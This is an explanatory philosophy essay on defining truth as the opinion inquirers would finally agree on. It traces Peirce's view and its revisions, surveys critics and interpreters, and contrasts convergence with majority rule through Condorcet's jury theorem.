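# Truth as the Limit of Inquiry: Defining Truth by What a Population Would Finally Agree On

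## What it means to define truth by convergence

A theory of truth is an attempt to explain what it is for a claim, such as "the kitchen table is two metres long", to be true. The American scientist and logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) began a tradition that explains truth in terms of inquiry. Roughly, a claim is true when people who looked into it far enough would come to agree on it and keep agreeing. Hilary Putnam, Jürgen Habermas, Crispin Wright and Cheryl Misak have each reworked the idea since.

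The most familiar rival is the correspondence theory, on which a claim is true when it matches how things are, whatever anyone believes. The claim about the table is true because there is a table in the kitchen and it is that long. Aristotle came close to this view when he wrote that it is true "to say of what is that it is", and early in the twentieth century Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore gave it its classic form, that a belief is true when a fact corresponds to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* applies the label to any view that makes truth a relation to some portion of reality. Critics have long complained that nobody has explained this relation very well. We can point to the table and its length, but it is harder to say what "there is no table in the hall" or "torture is wrong" matches.

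Deflationists think that the request for an explanation is itself the mistake. They start from a rule that nearly everyone accepts:

"p" is true if and only if p.

"The kitchen table is two metres long" is true if and only if the kitchen table is two metres long, and the same rule applies to any other claim. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski required that every instance of this rule follow from any adequate theory of truth. Realists and anti-realists can both meet this requirement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) makes clear. The deflationary theory adds that there is nothing more to truth than this rule, so calling a claim true says no more than making the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) illustrates this with two truths. Political history explains why Caracas is the capital of Venezuela, and the physics of the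 solar system explains why the earth revolves around the sun. According to deflationists, the two truths have nothing further in common for a theory of truth to describe. The word "true" is still useful, because it lets a speaker endorse many claims at once ("everything in the inventory is true") without repeating them. On this view, the question of what truth consists in has no answer, so it is a mistake to answer it with either correspondence to the facts or acceptability at the limit of inquiry.

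Epistemic theories of truth explain truth through belief, justification, inquiry or agreement. Pascal Engel, in *Truth*, gives their general form as "X is true if and only if X satisfies some epistemic condition". Present justification cannot be the condition, because all the available evidence may point to the guilt of someone who is innocent, an example from Raatikainen's *Truth and Theories of Truth*. A person can also have good reason for a belief on Monday and lose it on Tuesday. The serious versions therefore idealise, appealing to the reasons people would have in much better circumstances than their own. In the journals, deflationary theories have largely replaced epistemic ones as the main competitor to correspondence, a decline Raatikainen attributes to accumulated objections. The idealised versions are still the natural place to look for anyone who suspects that truth and inquiry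 are connected.

### A definition of truth and a test for it

Much of the dispute depends on the distinction between a test and a definition, which Bertrand Russell pressed against the pragmatist William James, who had linked truth to usefulness. Russell's *Philosophical Essays* (1910) illustrates it with a library catalogue. We can find out whether a book is in the library by looking in the catalogue, so the catalogue is a test, or in Russell's word a "criterion", of the book's being there. Property A is a criterion of property B when the same things have both, and a useful one when A is easier to detect. But people who say that the book is in the library mean that it is somewhere on the shelves, not that the catalogue lists it. Russell adds that this would still be so if the catalogue were perfect, so even a test that coincides exactly with what it tests for is not a definition of it.

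Suppose four people measure a table separately and each writes down two metres. Their agreement is good evidence of the table's length, since four independent slips would rarely produce the same figure. But if all four borrowed the same stretched tape, and the table is really 2.03 metres long, they agree and are wrong. Agreement was still a sensible test, but it could fail because "two metres long" does not mean "four people read off two metres".

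Russell also argues that to show that a property is a reliable sign of truth, we must find the two together in many cases, and so we must already know what is true in those cases. We trust independent measurements because they have rarely turned out wrong when we checked them in some other way. It is hard to see how anyone could check agreement in general like this.

Richard Kirkham separates three things a philosopher of truth might seek: what it is for a statement to be true, a mark by which to judge whether a statement is probably true, and what people are doing when they call a statement true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), theories in Peirce's tradition do well at the last two but are much weaker as accounts of what truth is. Some of their defenders agree. Misak regards a strict definition of truth as pointless and instead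 offers what she calls an elucidation, an account of how the concept works in asserting and inquiring. Susan Haack replies to the objection that the pragmatists explained what a concept means by the difference it makes in practice, so they would never have accepted such a sharp distinction between definitions and tests. That reply depends on the pragmatist account of meaning, which Russell's catalogue gives fair reason to doubt. The idea is boldest, and easiest to assess, when proposed as a definition.

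### The convergence definition

Someone who wants to define truth by agreement can accept everything about the stretched tape. The four people had not finished. Had they compared the tape with another one, they would have given up their figure, and it is the figure they could not be brought to give up that counts. This leads to the convergence definition:

*A claim is true if and only if all who examined it with all the evidence and arguments would come to accept it and nothing further would make them give it up.*

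The "if and only if" joins two claims. The first is that agreement of this kind is never mistaken, and the second is that such inquirers would come to accept every truth. A critic may attack either claim without attacking the other. Misleading evidence threatens the first, and facts that have left no trace, if there are any, threaten the second.

Together with the rule that "p" is true if and only if p, the definition implies that the kitchen table is two metres long if and only if everyone who examined the matter with all the evidence and arguments would eventually and permanently accept that it is. This is a claim about the table, not only about the word "true", and the same reasoning applies to everything else people make claims about. Many readers find this hard to accept, since a table's length does not seem to depend on anyone's opinion.

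The sentence has a weaker reading, though. A criterion of truth, in Russell's sense, is a property that all true things have and nothing else has. A believer in correspondence could therefore accept the biconditional (the "if and only if" statement) as a fact about very good inquirers, who would find out everything and make no mistakes. A definition must add that being true consists in this kind of agreement. A good deal of confusion in the literature comes from switching between the two readings.

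Anyone can check whether four people with a tape measure agree, but their agreement does not work as a definition of truth. Final agreement on all the evidence is at least a candidate for a definition, though nobody can use it as a test because nobody has all the evidence. Misak concedes that, on the Peircean view, a person may well have true beliefs and never be in a position to judge that they are true.

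The main reason to define truth by convergence is that the alternatives look worse. If truth were simply what people now accept, a household that had always taken its table to be two metres long could not have been wrong, and the truth about the table would change on the day they measured it and found 2.03 metres. James sometimes wrote as if a belief became true when someone verified it, and Raatikainen objects that we ordinarily suppose it was true all along. The convergence definition is consistent with that ordinary view, because before anyone measured the table it was already the case that thorough inquirers would settle on 2.03 metres.

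The opposing worry is that correspondence separates truth from inquiry. If truth is a match with a reality that doesn't depend on our methods, then it seems possible that all the evidence there could ever be, perfectly weighed, would lead everyone to a falsehood. Epistemic theorists find that possibility either intolerable or empty, and they rule it out by definition. Putnam, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, wanted truth to be "independent of justification here and now, but not independent of all justification". It is doubtful that a definition can defeat the sceptic, who can still ask whether our present methods lead anywhere near what ideal inquirers would accept. But the wish to make truth independent of present opinion while keeping it within reach of inquiry is reasonable, and many people share it.

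Another motive for the convergence definition is that it applies to subjects where it is hard to find facts for claims to match. People give reasons and evidence for moral claims and sometimes change their minds. On this definition, that is enough to ask whether the claims are true, in ethics or mathematics as much as in carpentry. If moral claims could be true only by corresponding to moral facts, they might seem unable to be true, since moral facts seem unlike anything physics or biology describes.

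### Four choices

The definition is still incomplete. Anyone who uses it has to answer four questions, and different answers give theories under which different claims are true.

The definition must first specify who the inquirers are. They might be the people now alive, all who will ever live, or any beings able to reason. A small group may share a blind spot, as the four did with their tape, and the definition would then count their shared error as true. In a larger group, blind spots tend to cancel out, but unanimity is harder to reach because one obstinate or confused member can prevent it. Most versions therefore rely on the agreement of people who are competent and willing to be moved by reasons, rather than on a vote among people as they are. These versions need an account of competence that does not amount to "good at finding the truth".

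For these inquirers, "all the evidence" could mean what anyone has gathered so far, what people will some day gather, or whatever anyone could have gathered by being in the right place at the right time. The difference hardly matters for the length of a table standing in the kitchen, but it matters a great deal if the table was burned a century ago and nobody recorded its length. It is also unclear what would count as all the arguments, because there may be no end to the arguments someone could construct.

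The limit is defined by stable acceptance, which begins at some stage of inquiry and is not overturned at any later stage. Inquiry therefore need not reach a last day when the final piece of evidence comes in and everyone agrees. If the accepted figure for the table goes from 2.00 to 2.03 and then never changes again, 2.03 is the stable figure, although the people who accept it may have no way of knowing that it won't change.

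Finally, the agreement may be one that *will* happen or one that *would* happen if people investigated. On the "will" version, a claim is true only if people actually investigate it. But nobody will ever measure most tables or count the leaves on a particular tree in a particular week, and it would be strange if there were no truth about these things just because nobody was interested. Nearly everyone who defends the idea has therefore moved to the "would" version. That version relies on subjunctive conditionals, which have their own logic.

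### How "would" works

The "would" version of the convergence definition uses sentences of the form "if this were so, that would be so". Philosophers usually call these counterfactuals, a misleading name, because the if-clause need not be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on counterfactuals has the example that if Jones had ingested arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now. A doctor might say this as a reason for thinking that Jones did ingest it. So the definition covers claims that people investigate thoroughly as well as those they neglect.

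On the standard account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, we judge a sentence of the form "if this happened, that would happen" by considering situations that differ from the actual one no more than the if-clause requires, and asking whether the other half holds there. To judge "If you dropped this glass, it would break," we keep the stone floor and gravity, change only the dropping, and find that the glass breaks. The test is also easy to apply to the measuring of a table, where we keep the table's length fixed, add some careful people with good instruments, and see what they conclude. It is much harder to apply when the if-clause describes people who have all the evidence and have heard all the arguments. Nothing like that has ever happened, and it is unclear how much of the actual world would have to change for it to happen.

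Adding a condition to the if-clause can also turn a true conditional of this kind into a false one. The philosopher Dohrn notes that Lewis's logic rejects strengthening the antecedent, the principle that would allow such additions freely. It can be true that a glass would break if you dropped it, and also true that it would not break if you dropped it and someone had covered the floor with a mattress. Likewise, it can be true that four people would agree on two metres if they measured the table, but that they would not if they measured it and then checked the tape.

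Agreement on a given body of evidence therefore never guarantees agreement on a larger one, which is why the definition's last clause requires that nothing further would make the inquirers give the claim up. The conditional may also change from true to false if the inquirers are a little more patient or hear the arguments in a different order, so a definition with a vague if-clause does not settle which claims are true.

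## Peirce's final opinion and how he revised it

Peirce arrived at his account of truth by asking how people come to hold beliefs. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he treats a belief as a habit that guides action, and doubt as an uneasy state that a person struggles to escape. The Assassins, he writes, rushed to their deaths at their leader's command because they believed that obedience would win them everlasting happiness, and they would not have done so if they had doubted it. He calls the struggle to get from doubt to belief inquiry. Only a real doubt can start an inquiry, so writing down a question is not enough, and the inquiry ends when the doubt ends. Peirce infers that the sole object of inquiry is to settle opinion. A firm belief satisfies us whether or not it is true, even if we imagine that we also want a true one.

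If that is right, any method of settling opinion should work, and Peirce compares four to see which would last. Someone who follows the method of tenacity picks an answer, repeats it and avoids whatever might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Peirce does not call this method irrational, since a man who follows it never set out to be rational. He objects that it fails among other people, because unless the man becomes a hermit he will meet some who think differently, and in some saner moment it will occur to him that their opinions are as good as his.

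Under the method of authority, a state or a church fixes everyone's beliefs, as the tenacious man fixes his own, by teaching one doctrine, keeping people ignorant of the others and punishing dissent. Peirce ranks this method far above tenacity and grants that it has kept whole populations steady in their beliefs for very long periods. But no institution can regulate opinion on every subject. A few people always notice that people in other countries and ages have believed different things, and that they themselves believe what they do only because of how they happened to be brought up.

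People might instead talk freely and settle on whatever seems "agreeable to reason". Peirce calls this the a priori method. Plato, for example, found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the heavenly spheres should be proportional to the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Peirce thinks most metaphysicians have worked this way, and that their opinions swing back and forth much as fashions do.

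That leaves the method of science, whose followers let their beliefs depend on something that their thinking cannot affect. They assume that real things exist independently of anyone's opinion and act on our senses according to regular laws, so that anyone with enough experience who reasons enough about it will reach the one true conclusion. Peirce adds that only this method can be misapplied by its own standards. Under the method of tenacity, whatever a man thinks he must do to protect his belief counts as right, whereas a scientist can reason badly and further investigation can show it.

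Peirce began by claiming that settled opinion is all we want, which gives a contented hermit no reason to change his ways. Yet near the end of the essay he appeals to a person's wish that his opinions should "coincide with the fact", which looks like the wish for truth he had earlier dismissed as a fancy. He can partly repair this weakness in his argument, because he also holds that people who see that some accident produced their belief will start to doubt it, so concern for the facts helps keep a belief settled. But he attributes this reaction only to "some people". Whether or not the argument succeeds, Peirce's theory of truth depends on the comparison of methods. Agreement produced by censorship or fashion does not count, however long it lasts.

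### The fated opinion

A year later, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce proposed a rule for explaining what an idea means, which philosophers now call the pragmatic maxim. The rule is to list the effects that we expect a thing to have and that might conceivably matter in practice. Our idea of those effects is our whole idea of the thing. For instance, to call something hard is to expect that many other substances will not scratch it.

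He then applies the rule to reality. He accepts the abstract definition of the real as whatever has its character independently of what anybody thinks, but he thinks it leaves the idea unclear, so he asks what effects real things have. He answers that they cause beliefs. Since people can have false beliefs too, he needs a practical difference between the true and the false ones, and he finds that investigation leads people to agree on the true ones.

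Peirce's example is the speed of light. One investigator studies the transits of Venus and the aberration of the stars (a small yearly shift in their apparent positions). Another uses the oppositions of Mars and the eclipses of Jupiter's satellites. Others follow the methods of the French physicists Fizeau and Foucault, or compare measurements of electricity. They may get different figures at first, but as each improves the method, the figures move together towards what Peirce calls a destined centre. He concludes that the truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and that the real is what this opinion represents. He explains in a footnote that he uses "fated" without superstition, to mean only that something is sure to happen, as we are all fated to die.

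The example is well chosen because an astronomer watching Jupiter and a physicist in a laboratory share hardly any sources of error, unlike the four people who measured a table with one stretched tape. The astronomer's and the physicist's figures would be very unlikely to agree if light did not travel at about that speed. A correspondence theorist could accept all of this and treat the convergence as excellent evidence of a speed that light has regardless of what anyone concludes. Peirce goes further and says that such an opinion is "what we mean by the truth".

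Peirce considered the objection that if the real is independent of what anybody thinks, it cannot depend on what people finally think. He replied that reality has to be independent of what you or I or any finite number of people think, but not of thought in general. Perversity might lead all of humanity to accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the species survived, but that would not make the claim true. If another species with a talent for investigation arose after our extinction, it would have to come to the true opinion in the end. So even in 1878, Peirce did not identify truth with anything that human beings will actually agree on.

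Scholars dispute whether Peirce meant to say what reality consists in. In 1877 he wrote as if real things produce the agreement, and in 1878 as if being real just is being the object of the agreement. Klemick, in *Constitution, Causation, and the Final Opinion*, argues that Peirce held both views, and that he could because he had a thin notion of causes. In 1871 Peirce had asked whether saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a soporific power tells us anything more than that people who take it go to sleep. He treated external things the same way in an 1872 draft, where he held that saying they cause our observations is an inverted way of saying that our observations will lead us to one conclusion. The drafts are good evidence for Klemick's reading of the early Peirce, though that reading makes the early Peirce more of an idealist than many of his admirers would like.

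### From "will" to "would"

Peirce's 1878 statement is a prediction, since people who are fated to agree will agree. In the same essay he imagines a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it. He says it would not be false to call this diamond soft, because what would have happened in circumstances that never arose is "not a question of fact", only a question of how best to arrange the facts. Because he believed this, he could hardly define truth by what inquirers *would* agree on, since there would be no fact about it, and he defined it by what they will agree on instead.

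Peirce later gave up this view of the diamond. According to Klemick, by 1905 he allowed that a thing's powers depend on merely possible experience as well as on what actually happens. Atkins (2018), in *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion*, gives another reason for the change. The early Peirce held that all mental action has the nature of a valid inference, which makes it natural to think that minds are destined to reach the right answer. He later rejected that theory of mental action.

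Peirce revised his view in stages. In 1871 he wrote that people would reach final agreement on every question, given enough time. In about 1885, answering the philosopher Josiah Royce, he argued that only an infinitesimal proportion of questions would never get an answer if the human race lasted indefinitely and people took enough interest. As evidence, he pointed to the directories, guidebooks and dictionaries full of matters that nobody disputes any more.

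By 1893 Peirce was less confident that inquiry would converge. Liszka (2019), in *Peirce's convergence theory of truth redux*, traces some of Peirce's changes to his 1878 essay back to that year. Peirce had originally written that the followers of science were "fully persuaded" that investigation would solve every question to which they could apply it. He now wrote that they were animated by a "cheerful hope", and he changed the "great law" of convergence to a "great hope". In a reply to the philosopher Paul Carus that year, he wrote that we cannot be quite sure the community will ever settle on an unalterable conclusion about any given question, and may only hope for one on the particular questions we are working on.

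Peirce changed his wording about agreement from "will" to "would". The first printing of *The Fixation of Belief* describes a method by which everyone's ultimate conclusion "shall be the same". He later added "or would be the same if inquiry were sufficiently persisted in". In a dictionary entry of 1901, he connected truth with the ideal limit towards which endless investigation "would tend to bring scientific belief". He used the example that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. Its truth, he wrote, consists in the fact that the more archaeologists and others learn, the harder they will find it to resist that conclusion, or would if they studied forever. In 1908, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents alongside these, he wrote that if truth consists in satisfaction, it must be the satisfaction people would find if they pushed inquiry to its "ultimate and indefeasible issue",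 not any actual satisfaction.

Peirce thus no longer defined truth by an agreement that will happen, and he no longer promised that every question has a true answer. Both changes appear in a 1907 text. Klemick quotes it in *Of Hopes and Hinges* to show that Peirce still explained truth as the result to which sufficient inquiry would lead, but conceded that "we cannot know that there is any truth concerning any given question".

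In 1905 Peirce wrote that if opinion on a question would swing back and forth forever, however favourable the circumstances, then the question has no true answer. For such a question neither the claim nor its denial is true, which conflicts with the law of excluded middle, the principle that one or the other always is. Peirce accepted this conflict. According to Klemick, Peirce regarded the general law as an unjustified leap from the hope we have about each question when we take it up. Lost facts are the hardest case for him, because few people would say that the past had no definite character wherever it has left no trace.

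### Russell's last man and his only sage

Bertrand Russell attacked Peirce in 1939, in an essay on the logic of the pragmatist John Dewey. He took the final opinion to be the last one anyone holds, and observed that the last man on earth will presumably be busy keeping warm and finding food, and his opinions are unlikely to be wiser than ours. Legg (2014), in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth*, replies that the "end" of inquiry is its aim, not its finish. Peirce idealised what scientists already do, as physicists idealise a surface when they reason about a frictionless plane, and never described a date by which people would have settled every question.

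The reply is good, and Peirce had anticipated it with his imaginary species that takes up investigation after we are gone. But it depends on defining truth by what people would finally agree on. If truth were whatever people will in fact end up believing, the last man's opinions would matter a great deal, and Peirce's word "fated" did suggest that reading.

Russell also remarked on a less familiar part of the 1901 entry, where Peirce wrote that a statement can be true only if it does not profess to be exactly true. The figure 3.14159 for π is slightly off, and adding decimal places reduces the error but never removes it. Peirce thought all scientific statements are inexact in this way. Russell answered that this would make Epimenides, the legendary Cretan who declared that all Cretans were liars, "the only sage". On that view, if a statement must confess its own falsehood to be true, nobody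 is wiser than a man who admits he is lying.

Legg defends Peirce by pointing out that an individual has limited powers and takes part in a search that an indefinitely large community carries on. This explains why Peirce wanted people to be modest about their claims, but it doesn't quite answer the joke. Measurements allow a more direct answer, since "The table is 2.03 metres long, to within half a centimetre" states its own inaccuracy and is simply true. But "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" has no margin of error, and it is hard to see what someone who asserts it ought to confess.

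In *Truth, Rationality, and Pragmatism* (2000), Christopher Hookway attributes to Peirce the milder view that a person who puts a claim forward as true expects some permissible refinement or qualification of it to prove defensible in the long run. This view avoids Russell's joke, since nobody has to declare their own statement false. It is also looser than the convergence definition, which requires inquirers to keep accepting the claim itself, not an improved version of it. Someone who said that a table was two metres long might have spoken truly if "2.03" counts as a refinement of "two" rather than a correction, but Peirce gives no rule for telling refinements from corrections.

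### Approximation, a common destination, and consensus

Much of the disagreement about Peirce comes from the word "convergence", which covers several things in his writings. Liszka separates three. The first is approximation, in which the results of sampling and measuring get closer to a value. The second is a common destination, where people who start from different places and use different methods arrive at the same result, as the investigators of light did. Liszka compares this with scientists' independent discoveries, such as Newton's and Leibniz's of the calculus. The third is consensus, in which the investigators' opinions come to agree.

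Inquiry can get closer to the truth without every competent inquirer coming to agree. Louis Agassiz, whom Liszka calls the greatest biologist of his generation, never accepted Darwin's theory even as evidence for it accumulated, although his own students did. Liszka explains that evidence gives people a reason to believe, and they ought to respond to it, but it does not push them into belief as one billiard ball pushes another. He therefore takes approximation to the truth to be more basic than agreement. Good methods bring the results of inquiry close to the truth, the results give competent people reason to agree, and in the long run most of them do.

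He also thinks Peirce could prove the basic step with the law of large numbers, a theorem in probability. Suppose a fraction *p* of the balls in an urn are red, and someone draws a ball at random *n* times, noting its colour and putting it back each time. Jacob Bernoulli proved, in a result published in 1713, that the probability that the fraction of red balls in the sample differs from *p* by more than a given margin, however small, falls towards zero as *n* grows. The typical error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). If 30 per cent of the balls are red, that is about 4.6 percentage points after a hundred draws and less than half a point after ten thousand.

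Émile Borel proved a stronger version in 1909. With probability 1, there comes a stage after which the running fraction stays within the chosen margin for good. This is very close to stable acceptance. Peirce held that all reasoning that goes beyond its premises judges a whole by a sample of it. If so, Liszka argues, it is a mathematical certainty, and not just a hope, that inquiry would approach the truth if people persisted in it. Peirce's 1902 application to the Carnegie Institution supports Liszka's argument. In it, Peirce wrote that induction, if people persist in it, cannot ultimately lead to a false conclusion, even in a universe that a malign power runs to mislead them.

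Peirce did add an important condition, that people must conduct the induction rightly. Suppose the four people with the stretched tape measure their table a million times. Their average will settle at 2.00 metres, but the table is 2.03 metres long. The theorem guarantees that an average approaches the mean of whatever process produces the readings, but not that the process is fair. Finding out whether it is fair is a large part of scientific work.

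A deeper difficulty for defining truth this way is that *p* is simply the share of balls that are red, whether or not anyone draws one. The theorem relates this share to what sampling would find. It therefore supports the claim that very good inquirers would discover the truth about the urn, which a correspondence theorist can happily accept, but not the claim that the truth about the urn consists in what they would discover.

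Most claims are not about proportions, either. To test whether Caesar crossed the Rubicon, or whether the earth goes round the sun, people work out what else should be true if the claim is true, then check. Peirce called this qualitative induction. Treating a theory's predictions as balls in an urn, and estimating from a sample what share of them come true, would require us to count predictions. Legg quotes Peirce denying that we can, because predictions "are not units" and one may be more detailed than another. Hookway agrees that statistical sampling was Peirce's model for science, but adds that Peirce understood how other kinds of testing differ from it and how bad luck can delay progress for a long time.

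Even about simple measurement, Peirce sometimes claimed less than Liszka attributes to him. In 1900 he described people repeatedly measuring the distance to a fire, with results that cluster around one figure. He admitted that after a billion trials something new might appear and the clustering might weaken. He wrote that it is "our hope" that there is a value the results would approach without limit. Liszka has shown that Peirce went on claiming mathematical certainty for induction long after 1893, which any account of his development has to accommodate, but not that this certainty extends to inquiry in general.

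### Indefeasible belief or regulative hope

Misak warns against identifying Peirce's account of truth with his account of induction, and Liszka wrote partly to answer her. Misak starts from consensus. She holds that a true belief is indefeasible, meaning that no further inquiry would overturn it. Once we could no longer improve on a belief, she sees "no point in withholding the title 'true' from it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On her view, calling a claim true commits the speaker to its surviving whatever investigation turns up.

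Misak's reading suits subjects that have no quantities to measure, and it avoids Quine's complaint that one number can be nearer than another to a limit but one theory cannot. She concedes to Quine that inquiry can go badly wrong for generations. Her reading is less good at explaining the language of approximation that Peirce used throughout his life, which Legg complains she disregards. It also gives no reason to expect that inquiry will produce indefeasible beliefs. By itself, it cannot distinguish a belief that nobody can improve because it is right from one that nobody can improve because the evidence has run out.

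Hookway gives more weight to the changes Peirce made in 1893. Peirce had at first followed Kant in identifying the assumptions that inquiry cannot do without and treating them as established. He came to think that if an assumption is indispensable, that is a good practical reason to hope it is true but no reason to believe it. The assumption that a question has an answer on which inquirers would converge is then a regulative hope, which people adopt because investigating would make no sense without it.

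In an example from 1901, which Klemick discusses, Peirce describes the end of a hand of whist, with three cards left to each player. The player who leads may see that she can win the odd trick only if the remaining cards lie in a certain way, so she plays as if they do. That is logical, but it gives her no evidence about where the cards are. Peirce made the same point about his bank account. He may need to have 500 dollars there because he has written cheques for that amount, but he never found that this need affected the balance.

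Hookway's reading explains why a sensible person investigates without a guarantee of success. It also allows for lost facts, because on his view Peirce is describing what we commit ourselves to in accepting a claim, not requiring that every truth eventually be agreed on. But Peirce's texts contradict this view, since he still made claims about what truth is after his supposed retreat to hope. He wrote in 1901 that the truth about Caesar "consists in" the fact that study would force the conclusion on us, and in 1905 that a question that would never be settled has no true answer.

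Klemick's reading fits the texts better because it separates what Peirce thought "true" means from what he hoped. Peirce never stopped holding that, by the meaning of the word, if a claim is true then people who inquired long enough and well enough would come to believe it. The hope is that the question in hand has a true answer in that sense. Klemick can thus accept both the changes of 1893 and the statements of 1905 and 1907, and his case seems the strongest as an interpretation of Peirce. But this reading leaves Peirce with the problem of lost facts. Klemick finds the resulting theory of truth implausible and keeps only the hope.

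Klemick questions whether the hope is strong enough to act on, using a lottery of ten tickets, each costing a dollar, with a prize of a million. I may reasonably hope to win, and that hope is a good reason to buy a ticket, but I would be foolish to put down a deposit on a mansion before the draw. Inquiry seems closer to buying the ticket. A historian who spends a year in an archive looking for the answer to a question risks wasting the year, but she doesn't need to think success likely, so long as the answer would be worth having and she doesn't know that there is none. Building an argument on the answer she hoped to find would be like putting down the deposit.

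## How the limit of argument differs from majority rule

The convergence definition defines truth as the opinion that would survive all the evidence and arguments. At any given moment, a majority, one person, or nobody may hold that opinion. Truth in this sense therefore differs from the majority view, which is whatever more than half of a group now believes. It also differs from actual consensus, which exists when everyone in the group believes the same thing, however they came to believe it.

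Suppose the nine members of a village history society disagree about whether a stone bridge was built before 1800. Eight think it was, because the guidebook gives a date of 1790. The ninth, Ruth, has found an 1823 contract in the county archive in which a mason undertakes to build the bridge. If she showed the others the contract and nothing turned up to discredit it, all nine would come to agree that the bridge was built after 1800. If Ruth moved abroad before telling anyone, the remaining eight would be unanimous that it was built before 1800, but they would still change their minds if they saw the contract. On the convergence definition, the truth about the bridge's date would therefore be the same after she left.

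But Ruth has no special authority. The contract may be for rebuilding an older bridge, which someone might discover by reading the mason's accounts. The majority would then have been right, although Ruth had better evidence. The whole group can also be wrong if no one has found the decisive evidence. If the contract were unread in the archive, all nine members would agree on the wrong date.

Ancient writers sometimes appealed to actual consensus, under the Latin name *consensus gentium*, the agreement of the peoples. In Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods*, the Epicurean Velleius argues that there must be gods because every people believes in them. His opponent Cotta asks how he could know what every people believes. Wide agreement has some value as evidence, but almost no one seriously defends it as a definition of truth, and the definition would fail by its own standard, since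 most people don't accept it.

How people reached agreement also matters. Perote-Peña and Piggins (2013), in *A model of deliberative and aggregative democracy*, point out that unanimity does not guarantee correctness, and that people who all agree from the start cannot learn from one another. They suggest that unanimity deserves more respect when persuasion produced it. A defender of the convergence definition would agree, but persuasion adds little when nine people have all read the same guidebook.

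### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet gave a better argument for majorities than the ancient one. He considered a group choosing by majority between two answers, exactly one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, that this probability is greater than one half, and that the voters are independent, so that learning that one of them is right gives no information about whether another is. Under these assumptions, and with an odd number of voters to avoid ties, a larger group is more reliable than a smaller one, and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

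Siscoe (2022), in *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy*, works through the case of three jurors who are each right 60 per cent of the time. The probability that two particular jurors are right and the other is wrong is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 14.4 per cent, and this can happen in three ways. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent. Adding these up gives 64.8 per cent. For *n* voters who are each right with probability *p*, we add up the terms

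C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

for every *k* that makes a majority, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. The formula gives these results:

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is 60% reliable | Majority right if each voter is 40% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% |

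As with Bernoulli's urn, the share who vote correctly settles near *p* as the number of voters grows. With enough voters, the majority will almost certainly be right if *p* is 60 per cent and wrong if *p* is 40 per cent.

A majority can be excellent evidence. If most of 101 independent and fairly reliable voters choose the same answer to a question, an outsider with no strong reason to doubt it should believe it. Similarly, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) argue from simulations and analysis in *How wise is the crowd* that when people estimate independently and without bias, agreement is a sign of accuracy under a wide range of conditions.

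Condorcet's jury theorem cannot support the idea that truth is what the majority thinks. Every number in the table is a probability of picking the correct answer, so the theorem assumes that a correct answer exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this reliance on facts about correctness the central philosophical commitment of jury theorems, and adds that these facts must not depend on who votes, how they deliberate or how the votes are counted. If the correct answer were by definition the one with the most votes, every majority would be right 100 per cent of the time and the theorem would be trivial. No group could have an average reliability of 40 per cent, because more than half of any group votes with its majority.

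The jury theorem is neutral between the convergence definition of truth and the correspondence theory, so people who hold either view can use it. It is compatible with the convergence definition because what people would accept after hearing every argument does not depend on how a particular jury votes.

The assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem are hard to satisfy. A secret ballot prevents voters from influencing one another, but their votes are still not independent in Condorcet's sense if something else influences them all. The four people who measured a table with one stretched tape made the same mistake without needing to speak to each other. Jurors hear the same witnesses, and most citizens read the same few newspapers. Four hundred votes that all depend on one guidebook are, when pooled, not much more reliable than the guidebook.

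The obvious repair is to require only that voters be independent *given* what they share. If everyone knows that the tape is stretched by a certain amount, one person's reading gives no further clue to another's. But the assumption that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong then becomes implausible, because misleading shared evidence makes each voter more likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker theorem, which requires only that voters be competent more often than they are incompetent to the same degree. The reliability of a very large group then approaches the probability that the shared circumstances are favourable, plus half the probability that they are neutral.

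For example, imagine trials in which the chief witness is honest nine times out of ten and otherwise lies convincingly. Each juror is right 70 per cent of the time when the witness is honest and 30 per cent of the time when the witness lies, which makes 66 per cent overall. A jury of thousands, deciding by majority, would be right in about 90 per cent of trials, because it would nearly always go wrong when the witness lied. Condorcet's original theorem, applied to the 66 per cent figure, would imply that such a jury was almost never wrong. Adding jurors would not correct these errors, but cross-examining the witness might, by exposing the lie.

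Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that even when voters are not independent, a suitable voting rule converges on the correct answer as the population grows, provided the average correlation between voters shrinks towards zero. A society in which people talk mostly to a few neighbours can meet this condition, but one in which everybody depends on a handful of sources does not.

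Competent voters can also get an answer wrong because of the form of the question. A panel of climate scientists may be good at judging whether the world will warm, but if they vote on whether it will warm by exactly 2.3 degrees, most will probably vote no, even if that figure is right. The final opinion might well be yes, because inquirers with all the evidence would include people who had measured the warming.

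### What a vote does with the evidence

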